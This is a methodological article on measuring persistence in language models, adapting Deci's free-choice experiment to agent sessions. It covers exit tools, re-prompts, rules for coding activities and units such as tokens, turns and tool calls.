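# Measuring persistence in language models across samples, turns and re-prompts

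## Where the measure comes from and what changes with a language model

Persistence is continuing an activity, or returning to it, when nothing in the situation requires it. Since the early 1970s, psychologists have treated it as evidence of intrinsic motivation, which means doing something for its own sake rather than because of a reward, order or pressure. When an experimenter pays someone for each puzzle solution, that person may be working for the money. If they continue after the pay has stopped and the experimenter has left the room, they probably have another reason, most obviously interest in the puzzle.

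Researchers can try the same inference on a language model, a program trained on large amounts of text to predict what comes next. A model sometimes continues with a topic or project that no user asked for, and researchers can easily count for how long. Interpreting the count is harder, partly because psychologists found problems with the original measure and partly because of how a language model runs.

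### The free-choice experiment

The measure comes from the doctoral work of Edward Deci, a social psychologist, who published it in *Effects of externally mediated rewards on intrinsic motivation* (1971). Deci called people intrinsically motivated when they receive "no apparent rewards except the activity itself", and asked what happens to that motivation when they are paid. He predicted that once payment stopped, people would do the activity less than they had before it began, because they would have come to see it as something they did for pay rather than out of interest. The dominant behaviourist view, as Ryan, Ryan and Di Domenico recount in *Beyond Reinforcement* (2019), was that payment would increase the behaviour while it lasted and that the behaviour would then gradually return to its old level.

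In the first experiment, 24 participants came to the laboratory three times, at least a day apart, to work on Soma, a set of three-dimensional pieces that fit together to match shapes in drawings. Partway through the first and third sessions, the experimenter left for eight minutes on the pretext of selecting more materials. During this free-choice period, participants could go on with the puzzles, read the magazines in the room or do whatever else they liked. An unseen observer timed them, and the score was the number of seconds they spent on the puzzles, from 0 to 480.

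In the second session, one group earned $1 for each puzzle solved, while the control group worked without any mention of money. In the third session, the experimenter told the paid group that there was not enough money to pay them again. Deci found that the paid group spent less free-choice time on the puzzles in the third session than in the first, while the control group showed no comparable drop.

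The experiment was thin evidence. Ryan and colleagues describe it as underpowered by modern standards, with only marginally significant effects. In a near-repeat that used praise instead of money, praised participants kept up their puzzle time while the control group's declined, but again the groups were small and differed at the outset. Deci also ran a field study at a college newspaper, where one team of headline writers earned 50 cents a headline for three weeks. This study had no free-choice period. Deci instead timed how long each headline took, assuming that faster work meant higher motivation. That inference is shakier, because a person who enjoys writing headlines might well spend longer on them.

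The method lasted. Ryan and colleagues list the conditions under which seconds spent on the puzzle count as a sign of intrinsic motivation: participants are alone, believe nobody is watching, may do as they choose, have other things to do and have no explicit incentive to continue. Each condition matters, since in a room without magazines, for example, a participant might work on the puzzle for eight minutes only out of boredom.

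### Asking people instead

The other common measure is a questionnaire. In the *Intrinsic Motivation Inventory (IMI)*, a standard set of items for laboratory studies, people rate statements such as "This activity was fun to do" from 1 to 7. The average rating on the interest and enjoyment items is the self-report measure of intrinsic motivation, and separate items cover pressure, competence and whether the person felt they had any choice. According to the inventory's notes, the correlation between reported interest or effort and the matching behaviour is often around 0.4. At that level, either measure accounts for about a sixth of the variation in the other (0.4 squared is 0.16), so neither can replace the other.

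Deci, Richard Koestner and Richard Ryan compared the effects of rewards on free-choice behaviour and self-reported interest in *A meta-analytic review of experiments examining the effects of extrinsic rewards* (1999), which pooled 128 studies. They expressed each effect as *d*, the difference between the rewarded and unrewarded groups in standard deviations. Rewards for taking part in an activity lowered free-choice behaviour by 0.40, rewards for completing it by 0.36 and rewards for doing it well by 0.28. Self-reported interest fell less than half as much, by 0.15 for taking part and 0.17 for completing. If scores follow a bell curve, a *d* of −0.40 places the average rewarded participant below about 66% of the unrewarded ones, and a *d* of −0.15 places them below about 56%.

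Behaviour may be the more sensitive measure, or free-choice time may pick up things other than interest, such as a feeling among people who have been paid that the job is now over. *Competitively Contingent Rewards and Intrinsic Motivation* (Vansteenkiste and Deci, 2003) lends some support to the second reading. Participants competed at puzzles for $3. Some of the losers heard that they had still met a respectable standard, and others received money for meeting the same standard. Those who got the money showed less intrinsic motivation in the free-choice period, yet the two groups reported the same enjoyment. Feeling competent explained the experiment's effects on enjoyment but not its effects on free-choice behaviour.

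### Persistence without interest

Ryan, Koestner and Deci, who had built the free-choice measure, raised the main objection to it in 1991. They argued that people still put pressure on themselves when outside rewards and orders are removed. Their example was ego involvement, a state in which a person's sense of worth depends on doing well at the task. An ego-involved person may keep working on a puzzle alone without any interest in it, and the measure counts that time the same as time spent out of interest.

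They tested this in three experiments, each comparing ego-involved participants with task-involved ones, who focused on the activity itself. When everyone received positive feedback, the ego-involved participants persisted less in the free-choice period. When the feedback failed to confirm that they had done well, they persisted more. The last experiment gave positive feedback to some participants and none to others. Ego-involved participants tended to persist less than task-involved ones after praise, and persisted more when they received no feedback. This makes sense if they were working to prove they could do well, because they could stop once they were praised but still had something to prove if they heard nothing or did poorly. Vansteenkiste and Deci later found the same pattern in their competition, where losers showed more ego-involved persistence than either winners or people who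 had not competed.

The difference appeared in the questionnaires from the first two experiments, where task-involved participants reported the interest and sense of choice that should accompany intrinsically motivated work, and ego-involved participants did not. According to the notes to the *Intrinsic Motivation Inventory (IMI)*, Ryan, Koestner and Deci therefore proposed treating free-choice behaviour as a sign of intrinsic motivation only when it correlates significantly with reported interest and enjoyment.

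That rule is sensible but has limits. A correlation shows that people who stayed longer also tended to report more interest, but it can't confirm that any one participant stayed out of interest. Detecting it also takes more people than many early studies had. If the true correlation is 0.4, a standard power calculation gives about 47 participants for an 80% chance of detecting it, and a study of Deci's original size would miss it about half the time. It is also obvious what the questionnaire items measure, so people who want to look interested can easily do so.

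### How a language model runs

A language model works on tokens, which are short pieces of text, often whole words and sometimes parts of words. Given the text so far, the model computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary. The software draws one token according to those probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats the step until it draws a special token that marks the end of the reply or the reply reaches a length limit. A setting called temperature controls how strongly the draw favours the most probable token. Because the draw is usually random, the same prompt can lead to different replies. Each output or session from the same model, prompt and settings is one sample. The context window is the text the model can take into account when it writes its next reply, and its maximum size is also counted in tokens.

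An ordinary program calls the model. It sends the opening prompt and receives a reply; each call with its reply is a turn. The reply may include a tool call, which is text in a fixed format that requests an action such as searching the web or saving a file. The program carries out the action, adds the result to the text and calls the model again. The program's designer decides what happens when a reply contains no tool call. Many programs end the session. Others send a re-prompt, a message such as "continue" or even an empty one, which starts another turn.

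An example with invented numbers shows how much the score can depend on what the program does when a model replies without calling a tool. The opening prompt states that the model has no task and offers a puzzle tool, a folder of articles, a notebook and an exit option (a tool that ends the session). The model opens a puzzle, works on it for eight turns, and in the ninth writes a closing remark about the solution without calling a tool. A program that stops at the first reply without a tool call records nine turns. If the program instead answers "continue", the model opens a second puzzle and then a third, until the program halts the session at its limit of 40 turns. The second score is more than four times the first, although the model and its first nine replies are the same.

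### What no longer carries over

Deci's participants were in the room for eight minutes whatever they did, even if they only stared out of the window. A language model has no such idle time, because it computes only when the program calls it, and nothing happens between calls that could count as waiting, resting or losing interest. Seconds are therefore a poor unit, since they mostly reflect the hardware and how busy it is, and researchers have to count tokens, turns or tool calls instead. The experimenter also has to decide what counts as doing nothing, either by supplying an exit option or by treating a very short reply as a refusal to go on. Otherwise every session will look like activity of some kind.

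Deci's procedure worked because the person giving instructions left the room. This can't be reproduced with a language model, because a model acts only when it is called, and everything it does immediately follows a message or at least the text of the session so far. "Continue" is close to an order. An empty message is less so, but a model trained to be helpful to users may still produce something in response.

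Memory makes the largest difference to the design. In Deci's 1971 experiment, participants had to carry the effect of the money in their heads from the second session to the third. A language model's trained parameters do not change in ordinary use, so a new session starts from the same point as the last one unless the program carries text across, such as a transcript, a summary or a file of notes. An experimenter who copied Deci's three sessions but began each with a blank context would find no lasting effect of reward, and could conclude nothing about motivation from that result. Practice and tiredness also do not build up between separate sessions, so the experimenter can test two versions of a prompt from an identical starting point. This is impossible with a person, who can come to a puzzle fresh only once.

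The same fact lets a researcher run a thousand sessions from one opening prompt, far more repetition than Deci could have had. The spread among those sessions comes from the random draw of tokens, whereas the spread among 24 people comes largely from differences between the people. A thousand samples can measure very precisely what one model does in one setup, but they are still samples from a single model.

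For a language model, "no reward" means that nothing in the session rewards or requires the activity. It leaves open how the model came to behave that way. Ryan and colleagues mention an old behaviourist reply to studies of play and curiosity in animals, that some earlier, unnoticed reinforcement must lie behind the behaviour, and they reject it as unsatisfactory. With chat models, the earlier reinforcement is known to exist. Developers commonly train these models by rewarding replies that human raters or automatic checks score highly, and a habit of carrying on may be one of the results.

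A persistence score therefore describes a model together with its prompt, its program and its limits. "Model A persists for 14 turns" is an incomplete statement. A complete version, again with invented figures, is that Model A spent a median of 14 turns on its first chosen activity over 200 sessions, with a given opening prompt, empty re-prompts, a stated temperature, an exit option and a limit of 50 turns. Deci's scores also depended on the setup, and a better magazine would presumably have lowered them. But researchers can check whether people who favoured the puzzle in the laboratory also do puzzles at home. A language model always runs with some prompt and some program, so it has no natural setting to check against. The nearest substitute is to vary the setup and see which results stay the same.

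There are four kinds of measure. Measures of amount count the tokens and tool calls a model uses on an activity it has chosen. Measures of duration count the turns before it stops or moves to something else, and are the closest to the seconds Deci recorded. For return measures, the experimenter interrupts the activity and then leaves the model free to return to it or not, much as psychologists have done with people and half-finished tasks. For resumption measures, the experimenter opens a new context, where the unfinished work survives only in notes or files the program has kept, and records whether the model picks it up from where it left off.

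## Setting up a session and deciding what counts as one activity

Deci chose the activity before his experiment began, so an observer only had to time it. Experiments with language models often let the model choose the activity. The experimenter then has to decide how to run the session and where in the transcript one activity ends and the next begins.

### Prompt, tools and exit

The opening prompt for a free session should make clear that the model has no task, without suggesting an activity. *Read and Ignore* (Kozachek and Srivastava, 2026) ran ten models in folders of simulated public-service records, and three of its prompts left the model free: "Do what you want.", "You have no assigned task." and "Explore the environment and decide what to do." The last, though short, names an activity, so a model that spends 50 turns looking through folders may just be following the instruction. Tool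 descriptions can have a similar effect, since a long explanation of how to save notes suggests saving them. Researchers should therefore publish the whole prompt, including tool descriptions.

The tools and files determine which activities are possible. Kozachek and Srivastava compared their folders of budgets, staffing tables and monitoring data with a nearly empty folder. On average, models produced something or set themselves a task in about the same share of free sessions, 18.7% with the records and 16.0% without. Individual models changed much more. Claude Sonnet 4 rose from 10.7% without the records to 32.2% with them, while Llama 3.1 8B fell from 49.3% to 33.9%. A model's score in a nearly empty folder may therefore not predict its behaviour in a full one well.

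They also kept the folders static. No new files arrived and nobody replied, so a report that a model wrote at turn 30 could not be a response to an outside event at turn 29. Persistence studies need the same precaution, because any outside event may interrupt or prolong an activity.

A missing tool can distort the record too. In 32.4% of the free sessions with records, the model wrote that it needed an instruction but had no tool for asking anyone. The program recorded these sessions as inaction. A researcher who counted only turns might mistake them for long, voluntary reading.

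*The LLM Has Left The Chat* (Ensign, Sleight and Fish, 2025) compares three forms of exit option: a tool that ends the conversation, a set phrase that does the same, and an inserted question asking whether the model wants to leave. The tool and the phrase add little computation, but both require additions to the system prompt (the standing instructions at the start of the context), and the model may lose track of these in a long session. The inserted question avoids those problems but requires extra calls. Its results also depend on which answer comes first, and the researchers estimated its false-exit rate at 22%.

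Models exited between 0.28% and 32% of conversations, depending on the model and method. The conversations continued real users' chats, some of them abusive, so the rates are weak evidence about behavior in free time. The effect of the method is still relevant to any study that offers an exit.

A tool is usually the simplest way to let a model end a free session, but the model may not use it. Kozachek and Srivastava included a "finish" action in every session. When they told models to look at the files and see what needed doing, eight of the ten models called it in fewer than 7% of sessions, while Apertus 8B, an open model, called it in 90%.

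A model that doesn't use the option to end a session may keep finding things to do, or it may rarely end sessions whatever it is doing. A short task with a clear end can help distinguish the two. In Kozachek and Srivastava's examples, DeepSeek V3 completed a file summary in three turns, while Llama 3.1 8B kept rewriting the summary for all 50 turns. Llama's long free sessions are weak evidence of persistence because it also failed to stop when its work was done.

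### Re-prompts, limits and notes

Standard agent software is designed for a model that has a task. Inspect, the evaluation software of the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), has a standard loop that responds to a reply without a tool call with the message "Please proceed to the next step using your best judgement", according to its *ReAct Agent* documentation. The message also tells the model to submit its answer if it has completed the task. A free session has no next step and no answer to submit, so this default would instruct the model to continue at a possible stopping point.

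Ending the session at the first reply without a tool call avoids this but can end a session too early, because models sometimes announce a tool call and then fail to make it. A reasonable compromise is to send an empty re-prompt and treat two consecutive replies without any action as a stop.

In practice, a session needs a length limit. *When Agents Do Not Stop* (2026), a study of agent programs that can loop forever, lists maximum turns, timeouts, retry limits and budgets among the usual ones. To measure persistence, the experimenter should set the limit in turns rather than minutes. The experimenter should also decide whether to tell the model about the limit, since a model told it has ten turns may plan a project to fill them.

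A session can also end because its text has filled the context window. Inspect stops the agent by default when this happens. If the experimenter has Inspect delete old messages instead, a limit on the number of messages may no longer work, because each deletion lowers the count. The log should record why each session ended, because only using the exit is a decision by the model to stop. The other possible causes are that the session reached its limit, the context window was full, or the software failed.

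After the program deletes or shortens earlier text, the model may repeat work because the first version is no longer in its input. Inspect can shorten the input while keeping the full history in its log, so researchers should save both.

Similar problems arise between sessions. *LLM Agents Beyond Utility* (2025) describes an agent that chose its own tasks over several runs linked by stored notes. Sometimes it failed to note that it had finished a task and set itself the same one in the next run. An experimenter counting returns to a task could easily record this as persistence. The agent chose the most varied tasks across runs when it stored the task, action and outcome together.

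### Three designs

These choices tend to come in three combinations, and each suits different measures.

| Design | What ends the session | What it can measure | What it leaves unknown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loop with no exit | The experimenter's limit | Share of the session spent on each activity, number of switches, time before a switch | Whether the model would have stopped |
| Capped session with an exit tool | The model or the limit | The same, plus total length up to the limit | Length beyond the limit |
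| Menu of set activities | The limit, or the model if it has an exit | Share of time on each option | Interest in anything not on the menu |

In a loop with no exit, the experimenter sets the total length. Suppose Model A would leave after three cycles if it could, and Model B after 300. In a ten-cycle loop, both run for ten cycles. The only evidence of persistence is how each model divides those cycles, for instance whether it spends all ten on one project or starts a new one each time.

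A session can have a turn limit and a tool that lets the model leave early. *AI Revealed Preferences* (Wang, Lobanova and colleagues, 2026) used this design for its free-time sessions, with a "done" tool and a limit of ten turns. A limit this low shows which models stop quickly but can't distinguish a model that would continue for 12 turns from one that would continue for 200.

A menu is the setup closest to Deci's room, with its puzzle and magazines. In *Probing the Preferences of a Language Model*, Tagliabue and Dung (2025) built a menu of four virtual rooms, each containing messages on a different theme, and showed the model every room before it chose. They shuffled the themes among the rooms in each session so that a habit of entering Room 1 would not be mistaken for a preference for its contents. Coding is easy because the experimenter defines the options and the program logs which room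 the model is in. However, the model can't choose an activity that nobody thought to include.

A capped session with an exit tool is the best default for measuring duration. A menu is better for comparing how strongly a model tends to stay with particular activities.

### Szeider's loop without a task

*What Do LLM Agents Do When Left Alone?* (Szeider, 2025) reports the best-known example of a loop with no exit. Szeider ran six models from four companies three times each, for exactly ten cycles per run. A cycle could contain several turns, in which the model called tools freely before writing a closing reply. That reply served as the model's note to itself for the next cycle, which the program started immediately. Szeider's later talk, *What Do LLMs Do When Left Alone?* (2026), describes the loop as having no termination condition.

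The models could write, read, list, search and delete notes in a permanent store. They could also message a human operator, who replied but normally did not start conversations. They could not run code or act on anything outside the system.

The prompt for each model included the sentence "You have no external task and can do what you want". It also described the model as an agent "designed for continuous exploration" and added that "you must proactively choose what to explore". A model that kept exploring for ten cycles was therefore following the prompt, so continuing is not by itself evidence of persistence here. The informative results are what each model explored and how often it changed direction.

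Szeider sorted the 18 runs into three patterns. Seven runs showed systematic production, in which the model set itself a project and worked through it with plans and drafts. Four showed methodological self-inquiry, in which the model ran experiments on itself. In one Gemini run, for example, the model predicted that it would open its next cycle with a message to the operator, but it opened the cycle by reading its notes. The remaining seven runs showed recursive conceptualization, in which the model wrote philosophically about its own nature. The table gives the number of runs in each pattern and the average counts per run.

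| Model | Production | Self-inquiry | Conceptualization | Memory operations | Notes at the end | Messages to operator |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 3 | 0 | 0 | 34.7 | 20.7 | 2.3 |
| o3 | 3 | 0 | 0 | 20.3 | 10.7 | 0.7 |
| Grok 4 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 16.0 | 5.7 | 2.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0 | 1 | 2 | 32.0 | 14.7 | 5.3 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0 | 2 | 1 | 30.7 | 23.3 | 8.3 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 0 | 0 | 3 | 38.7 | 31.7 | 7.7 |

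Three of the six models followed a single pattern in all their runs. If the 18 labels had been distributed among the runs at random, any given model would have had three matching labels about 9% of the time, so the split by model is probably real. But each model had only three runs, all at low temperatures (0 to 0.2), which make repeated runs more alike. The labels are also fairly loose. Szeider counted one Grok run that built a simulation of emotions as production, even though he noted its "philosophical undertones".

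The memory counts are harder to interpret. Claude Opus 4.1 and GPT-5 used memory most, at 38.7 and 34.7 operations per run, but they followed opposite patterns, so heavy memory use does not indicate one kind of activity. The gap between models also depends on whether operations or characters are counted. The o3 runs used about half as many memory operations as the Opus runs but wrote nearly as much text to memory, 19,300 characters against 22,000.

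The program passed the full history of messages and reasoning into every cycle, so none of the models needed the notes to keep a project going. The counts therefore can't show whether a model could resume its work from notes alone. The prompt also told each model that it maintained a database of memories, which may explain some of the models' use of the notes.

The operator also influenced the runs. In one Opus run, the operator questioned a link the model had drawn to Gödel's theorems, and the model turned to scientific theories of consciousness. The operator's later remark about being mortal led it to write about finitude. The Sonnet and Opus runs averaged about eight messages each over ten cycles, so outside replies could have redirected them many times. The o3 runs averaged fewer than one message, which makes them much better evidence of what a model does by itself.

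Szeider attributes the patterns to training data and architecture and doesn't claim that the models are self-aware. His comparison fits that explanation, since all six models received the same prompt and still behaved differently. But it can't separate the effects of training from those of architecture, and some settings, including the maximum reply length, also varied between models.

### One run, cut three ways

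A persistence score needs a rule for what counts as one activity, and Szeider's cycle-by-cycle description of O3-B, one of the o3 runs, shows why. In cycles 1 and 2, the model set out to build a knowledge base, chose ant colonies as its subject and studied ant colony optimization, a method in which simulated ants find good routes by marking the ones that work. In cycles 3 to 5, it proposed a "negative pheromone" to mark routes to avoid, and outlined a new algorithm. In cycles 6 and 7, it analysed the algorithm's mathematics and connected it to reinforcement learning, which trains programs through rewards. In cycles 8 and 9, it planned a simulation and wrote the code. In cycle 10, it checked the code by reasoning through it, found four bugs and planned to fix them.

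Three rules are common for dividing such a transcript into activities. Under a topic rule, an activity lasts as long as the subject stays the same. Under a project rule, it lasts as long as each step builds on earlier steps towards a connected goal. Under a product rule, a new activity starts whenever the model begins a new piece of output, such as an outline, a proof or a program.

| Rule | Activities in O3-B | Cycles in each |
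|---|---|---|
| Project | One: developing the ant-based algorithm, from background reading to code | 10, still unfinished |
| Topic | Three: ants and ant algorithms; mathematics and reinforcement learning; the safety simulation | 5, 2, 3 |
| Product | Four: survey; algorithm; mathematical analysis; simulation code | 2, 3, 2, 3 |

The first activity lasts two, five or at least ten cycles, depending on the rule. The rule also determines whether the experimenter saw the activity end. Under the product rule, the survey ended after two cycles, so its length is known. Under the project rule, the model was still planning repairs when the program stopped, so the length is censored, and ten cycles is only a minimum.

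Each rule is also open to interpretation. A stricter project rule might treat the new algorithm as a new goal, which would give two activities, one lasting two cycles and the other eight. A very loose project rule could count almost anything as part of the model's opening aim of building a knowledge base through exploration. The model would then count as persistent almost regardless of what it did.

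The choice of rule can change the result of a comparison between models. One of the Opus runs went through at least eight subjects, including the Ship of Theseus, Conway's Game of Life, chaos theory and game theory. Under a topic rule, that run looks far less persistent than O3-B. Under a project rule, it could reasonably count as one long inquiry into the model's own nature, which would make the two runs equally persistent.

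The research question should determine the rule. A project rule suits a study of whether models pursue long-term goals, while a product rule is better for studying whether they finish what they start. Topic is the easiest of the three to judge from the text, but grouping by topic overlooks the connection between ants and Python code in O3-B.

### Who applies the rule

Human coders are the best choice for a project rule because they can follow the reasoning that connects one step to the next. Two or more should code the same transcripts independently. The usual measure of their agreement is kappa, which corrects for agreement expected by chance. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance.

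Correcting for chance agreement matters for boundaries between activities because they are rare. Suppose a session has 50 turns, and so 49 gaps where a new activity might begin. Two coders each mark five boundaries and agree on three of them. They agree on 45 of the 49 gaps (92%), but 42 of those are gaps that both left unmarked. Chance alone would produce about 82% agreement, so kappa, which corrects for chance, is only 0.55. Coders may also place the same boundary one turn apart, so the coding rule should state in advance whether that counts as agreement.

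Agreement also depends on how much judgement a label requires. Kozachek and Srivastava report a kappa of 0.88 among four coders who labelled actions in the nearly empty folder, using broad categories such as exploration or writing a file. When pairs of practitioners later rated how substantial the models' written work was, kappa was 0.36. Deciding whether two turns belong to the same project probably takes more judgement than the first task and less than the second, so high agreement on actions may not carry over to project boundaries.

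A language model can do the coding far more cheaply. Wang and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 4.5 read each free-time session and describe it in its own words, then merged the descriptions into broader categories in later passes. This works well for finding out what models do, but less well for measuring how long they do it, because the merging sets how broad an activity is after the researchers have seen the data.

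The choice of judge matters too. When Szeider had six models rate the same run histories for signs of experience, on a scale from 1 to 10, the correlation between raters was only 0.23. Judges should agree more about activity boundaries, since ratings of experience are unusually subjective, but a study should still check its judge against human coders and preferably use a second model. A model that judges its own transcripts may also read connections into them that other judges would not see.

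The method that needs the fewest resources compares text embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent the meaning of a passage. The usual measure is cosine similarity, the cosine of the angle between two lists treated as vectors, which is 1 when the vectors point in the same direction. A simple rule starts a new activity when the similarity between a turn and the average of the current activity falls below a fixed threshold. Anyone can repeat the calculation exactly, but the result depends more on vocabulary than on purpose. In O3-B, the rule would probably separate the mathematics from the code, but it might count eight philosophical subjects written in the same style as one activity.

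Style also differs between models. Kozachek and Srivastava compared the wording of whole sessions and found that sessions from the same model tended to be similar. If one threshold were used for all models, the model with the most uniform style would look the most persistent. The threshold should therefore be based on transcripts that human coders have already divided into activities, including some from every model.

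Szeider instead used embeddings to encourage variety. When the model's reflections became too similar from one cycle to the next, with thresholds at 70% and 80% similarity, the program sent the model a message saying so. The message rarely appeared within ten cycles, but researchers studying persistence should switch such a feature off, since it discourages the behaviour they are measuring.

Whichever method they use, researchers should fix the rule before they see the data. Otherwise they can keep adjusting it, even without meaning to, until the models differ as expected. A good procedure is to write the rule using a few pilot sessions, settle the difficult cases there, and leave those sessions out of the results. Kozachek and Srivastava instead revised their categories and ran the model again on the same sample. Agreement between people and the model on one category rose from 0.50 to 0.63.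 Because they had reused the sample, they describe the final figures as calibration and not as a test on new data.

Reporting every result at two granularities, such as product and project, is also useful. In Kozachek and Srivastava's data, 84.1% of all turns counted as exploration, which suggests long and steady activity, but their finer categories show that 27.3% of all turns went on re-reading files. A full report might state that a model spent a median of 6 turns on its first product and 21 on its first project, with a kappa of 0.7 for the boundaries of both (these numbers are invented). If Model A outlasts Model B on both measures, the comparison does not depend on which definition of an activity is used. If Model A lasts longer only on projects, the narrower finding is that it connects its pieces of work into longer projects but does not stay longer with any one piece.

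## Counting tokens, turns and tool calls

Once researchers have divided a transcript into activities, they need a unit to measure how long each one lasted. Most agent software logs output tokens, turns, tool calls and clock time. These measures often give different results because each also depends on things other than the model's tendency to persist.

### Tokens

The token count of an activity is the number of tokens the model generates while pursuing it. Tokens are the finest unit, and they are useful even when a session has only one turn, such as an essay on a subject the model chose.

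Researchers should count only output tokens. At every turn the program sends the model the text of the session so far, and many logs include this input in the total. Suppose each turn adds 500 tokens, all written by the model. After 10 turns the model has written 5,000 tokens and received 22,500 as input, for a total of 27,500. After 20 turns it has written 10,000 and received 95,000, for a total of 105,000, which is nearly four times as much for twice as many turns. Token limits in Inspect cover both input and output by default, according to *Setting Limits*, a page of UK AISI's documentation for the software, so a researcher has to select output alone.

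Wordiness causes the largest errors. *OckBench* (Du, Kang and colleagues, 2025) gave models 200 problems in mathematics, coding and science and counted all the tokens they generated. Claude Opus 4.6 averaged 28,582 tokens per problem and Claude Opus 4.7 averaged 7,481, with nearly the same accuracy (84.5% and 83.0%). At about 82% accuracy, one setting of DeepSeek V4 Flash used 26 times as many tokens as one setting of GPT-5.4. The researchers chose problems on which models' output length differed most, so the gaps on ordinary work are probably smaller. But if one model writes four times as much as another to do the same thing, a token count will make it look four times as persistent. The effort setting, which controls how much a model reasons, has a similar effect. GPT-5.5 averaged 4,692 tokens per problem at medium effort and 13,271 at the highest level.

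Token counts also depend on the tokenizer, the software that splits text into tokens, because developers build their own. In *How Long Is a Piece of String?*, Roberts, Han and Albanie (2026) ran ten tokenizers on eight kinds of text. The highest and lowest token counts differed by 20% to 50% for most kinds, and by about 100% for digits and emoji. *Token-as-a-Utility* (2026) found that the highest count for identical text was 1.22 times the lowest in English, 1.09 to 1.21 times in programming languages, and more than five times in Tamil and Khmer. For English prose and code, the tokenizer therefore affects token counts much less than wordiness does.

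Token counts can mislead even when a researcher compares two versions of one model. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.7 in April 2026, it warned customers that a new tokenizer would turn the same text into 1.0 to 1.35 times as many tokens as before. Opus 4.7 could therefore score up to 35% higher than Opus 4.6 on a token measure while writing the same words.

Even within one model, the number of characters per token depends on the kind of text. Roberts and colleagues found that a token holds about 25% more characters in essays than in technical writing, and for most models nearly ten times more in essays or code than in strings of emoji. A model therefore uses far more tokens to draw a picture in emoji than to write an essay with the same number of characters.

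Researchers can correct for tokenizer differences by measuring length in a unit based on the text rather than on each model's tokenizer, a principle that *Tokenizer Myths and Where To Find Them* (2026) traces to work by Mielke in 2019. They can count characters or run a single tokenizer over every model's output. Neither method corrects for wordiness, which requires comparing the output with the same model's other work.

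Hidden reasoning is harder to deal with. Many models generate long reasoning before the visible reply. Anthropic's documentation page *Thinking* explains that customers receive at most a summary of this reasoning, written by a different model, but pay for all the original tokens, so the billed count doesn't match the text a researcher can see. OpenAI's *Reasoning models* describes a similar arrangement for the GPT models, whose reasoning tokens are invisible to customers but still take up space in the context window. A researcher can't convert hidden reasoning into characters or tell which activity it served. Several current Claude models also reject requests to switch reasoning off. The best approach is to report visible characters and billed output tokens separately, and to use the visible text when comparing activities.

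Limits on reply length also affect the count. Wang and colleagues allowed 4,096 output tokens per reply for models without reasoning and 16,384 for models with it. Szeider set limits from 1,200 to 4,096 for different models, which may also have affected their tool counts. A low limit can cut off a long reply, and the model may then use the next turn to finish it. This lowers the tokens per turn and raises the number of turns, even though the model is attempting the same work. Logs should record which replies hit the limit.

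Even a well-made token count includes repetition. In *How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money?*, Bai, Huang and colleagues (2026) ran eight models four times on each of 500 software-repair tasks. For the same model and task, the most expensive run cost about twice as much as the cheapest on average. Accuracy rose slightly from the cheapest run to the next and then levelled off, while the expensive runs contained many more repeated views and edits of the same files. *The AI Era's Lines of Code?* (2026) summarises several studies with similar results, and adds that some of the extra tokens came after the agent already had a working solution. In a free session, a model that continues after the work is finished might be interested, or it might not have recognised that it had finished, and a token count can't distinguish the two.

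### Turns and clock time

Turns are usually the best unit for measuring duration. In a session with an exit option, the model could have stopped at every turn, so the number of turns is the number of times it continued. The tokenizer and server speed don't affect this count.

In UK AISI's Inspect, each call to the model is a turn, whereas Anthropic counts a whole chain of tool calls and results, up to the model's closing reply, as one turn. If a user asks a question and the model runs a search, opens two pages in separate calls and writes an answer, that is four turns under Inspect's definition and one under Anthropic's. It is also eight messages, because the user's question and the three tool results count as messages too. A limit of "ten turns" could therefore allow ten model calls or ten long chains of them, so a study should state which definition it uses.

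The amount of work in a turn also varies. One model may request five web pages in a single reply, while another requests them one at a time and uses five turns. A program that accepts only one action per reply reduces this difference, although a model can still do a lot in one action by writing a long script. The program can also affect the number of turns by trimming what tools return. In one experiment described in *The AI Era's Lines of Code?*, removing 38.4% of the text returned by tools raised the total cost by 6.8%, because the agent used extra turns to investigate and re-read what was missing.

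Long sessions sometimes consist mostly of repetition. Kozachek and Srivastava gave models the prompt "Do what you want." In one session, Claude Sonnet 4 read every file once and finished at turn 9. In another, Mistral Small repeated the same actions for all 50 turns, and at turn 50 it re-read the introductory file it had opened at turn 1. Measured by turns alone, Mistral Small was more than five times as persistent. Studies should therefore report both the number of turns and the share of them that contain something new.

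Clock time mostly reflects the hardware. Anthropic's *Fast mode* runs the same model at up to 2.5 times the usual output speed, so ten minutes of writing could shrink to four with no change in the model's behaviour. Queues and failed requests also add time. Inspect reports a "working time" that leaves out most waiting, but it still depends on how fast the server generates text, and UK AISI warns that it can miss work done in the background. Clock time is still useful for planning the cost of an experiment and for recording activities that have a duration of their own. If a model starts a simulation that takes an hour to run, for example, the researcher should log that hour separately.

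### Tool calls and which of them count

Tool calls are easy to log, and longer prose doesn't raise the count. They also show that the model did something, whereas a reply with no call may only describe a plan.

A raw count of tool calls includes pointless ones. Kozachek and Srivastava describe a typical session in which Llama 3.1 8B spent 36 of its 50 turns listing folder contents. In between, it created four empty folders and wrote the same placeholder file three times. Its raw count would be close to that of a model that worked steadily on a report.

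A workable rule is to count a tool call towards an activity if the tool ran the call, the call's purpose belongs to the activity under the study's predefined coding rule, and the call was able to change something or return something the model didn't already have. The invented session below applies this rule to a model that decides to draw the Mandelbrot set, a fractal.

| Call | Result | Counts? |
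|---|---|---|
| Lists the folder before choosing a project | Works | No: no activity has begun |
| Writes a drawing program | Works | Yes |
| Runs the program | Stops at a mistake in the formula | Yes: the error is part of the work |
| Corrects the formula | Works | Yes |
| Sends a run command in the wrong format | The tool rejects it | No |
| Sends the same command again | The tool rejects it | No |
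| Runs the corrected program | Draws the picture | Yes |
| Runs it again without changes | Draws the same picture | No |
| Searches for news about a rocket launch | Works | No: another activity |
| Calls the exit tool | Ends the session | No |

Four of the model's ten calls count towards the drawing. Errors in the program need different treatment from badly formatted calls because debugging is a normal part of writing a program, while a badly formatted call only shows that the model had trouble with the tool. Counting every error would inflate the count most for the models that are worst at using the tool.

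Bai and colleagues found that in several of the more expensive models, including Claude Sonnet 4 and Kimi K2, about half of file actions were repeats on the same file. Some of this was probably wasted effort, but anyone who writes a long document edits the same file many times. The rule therefore counts a second edit if it changes the text, and a second reading only if the file has changed or the program has removed the earlier copy from the model's context.

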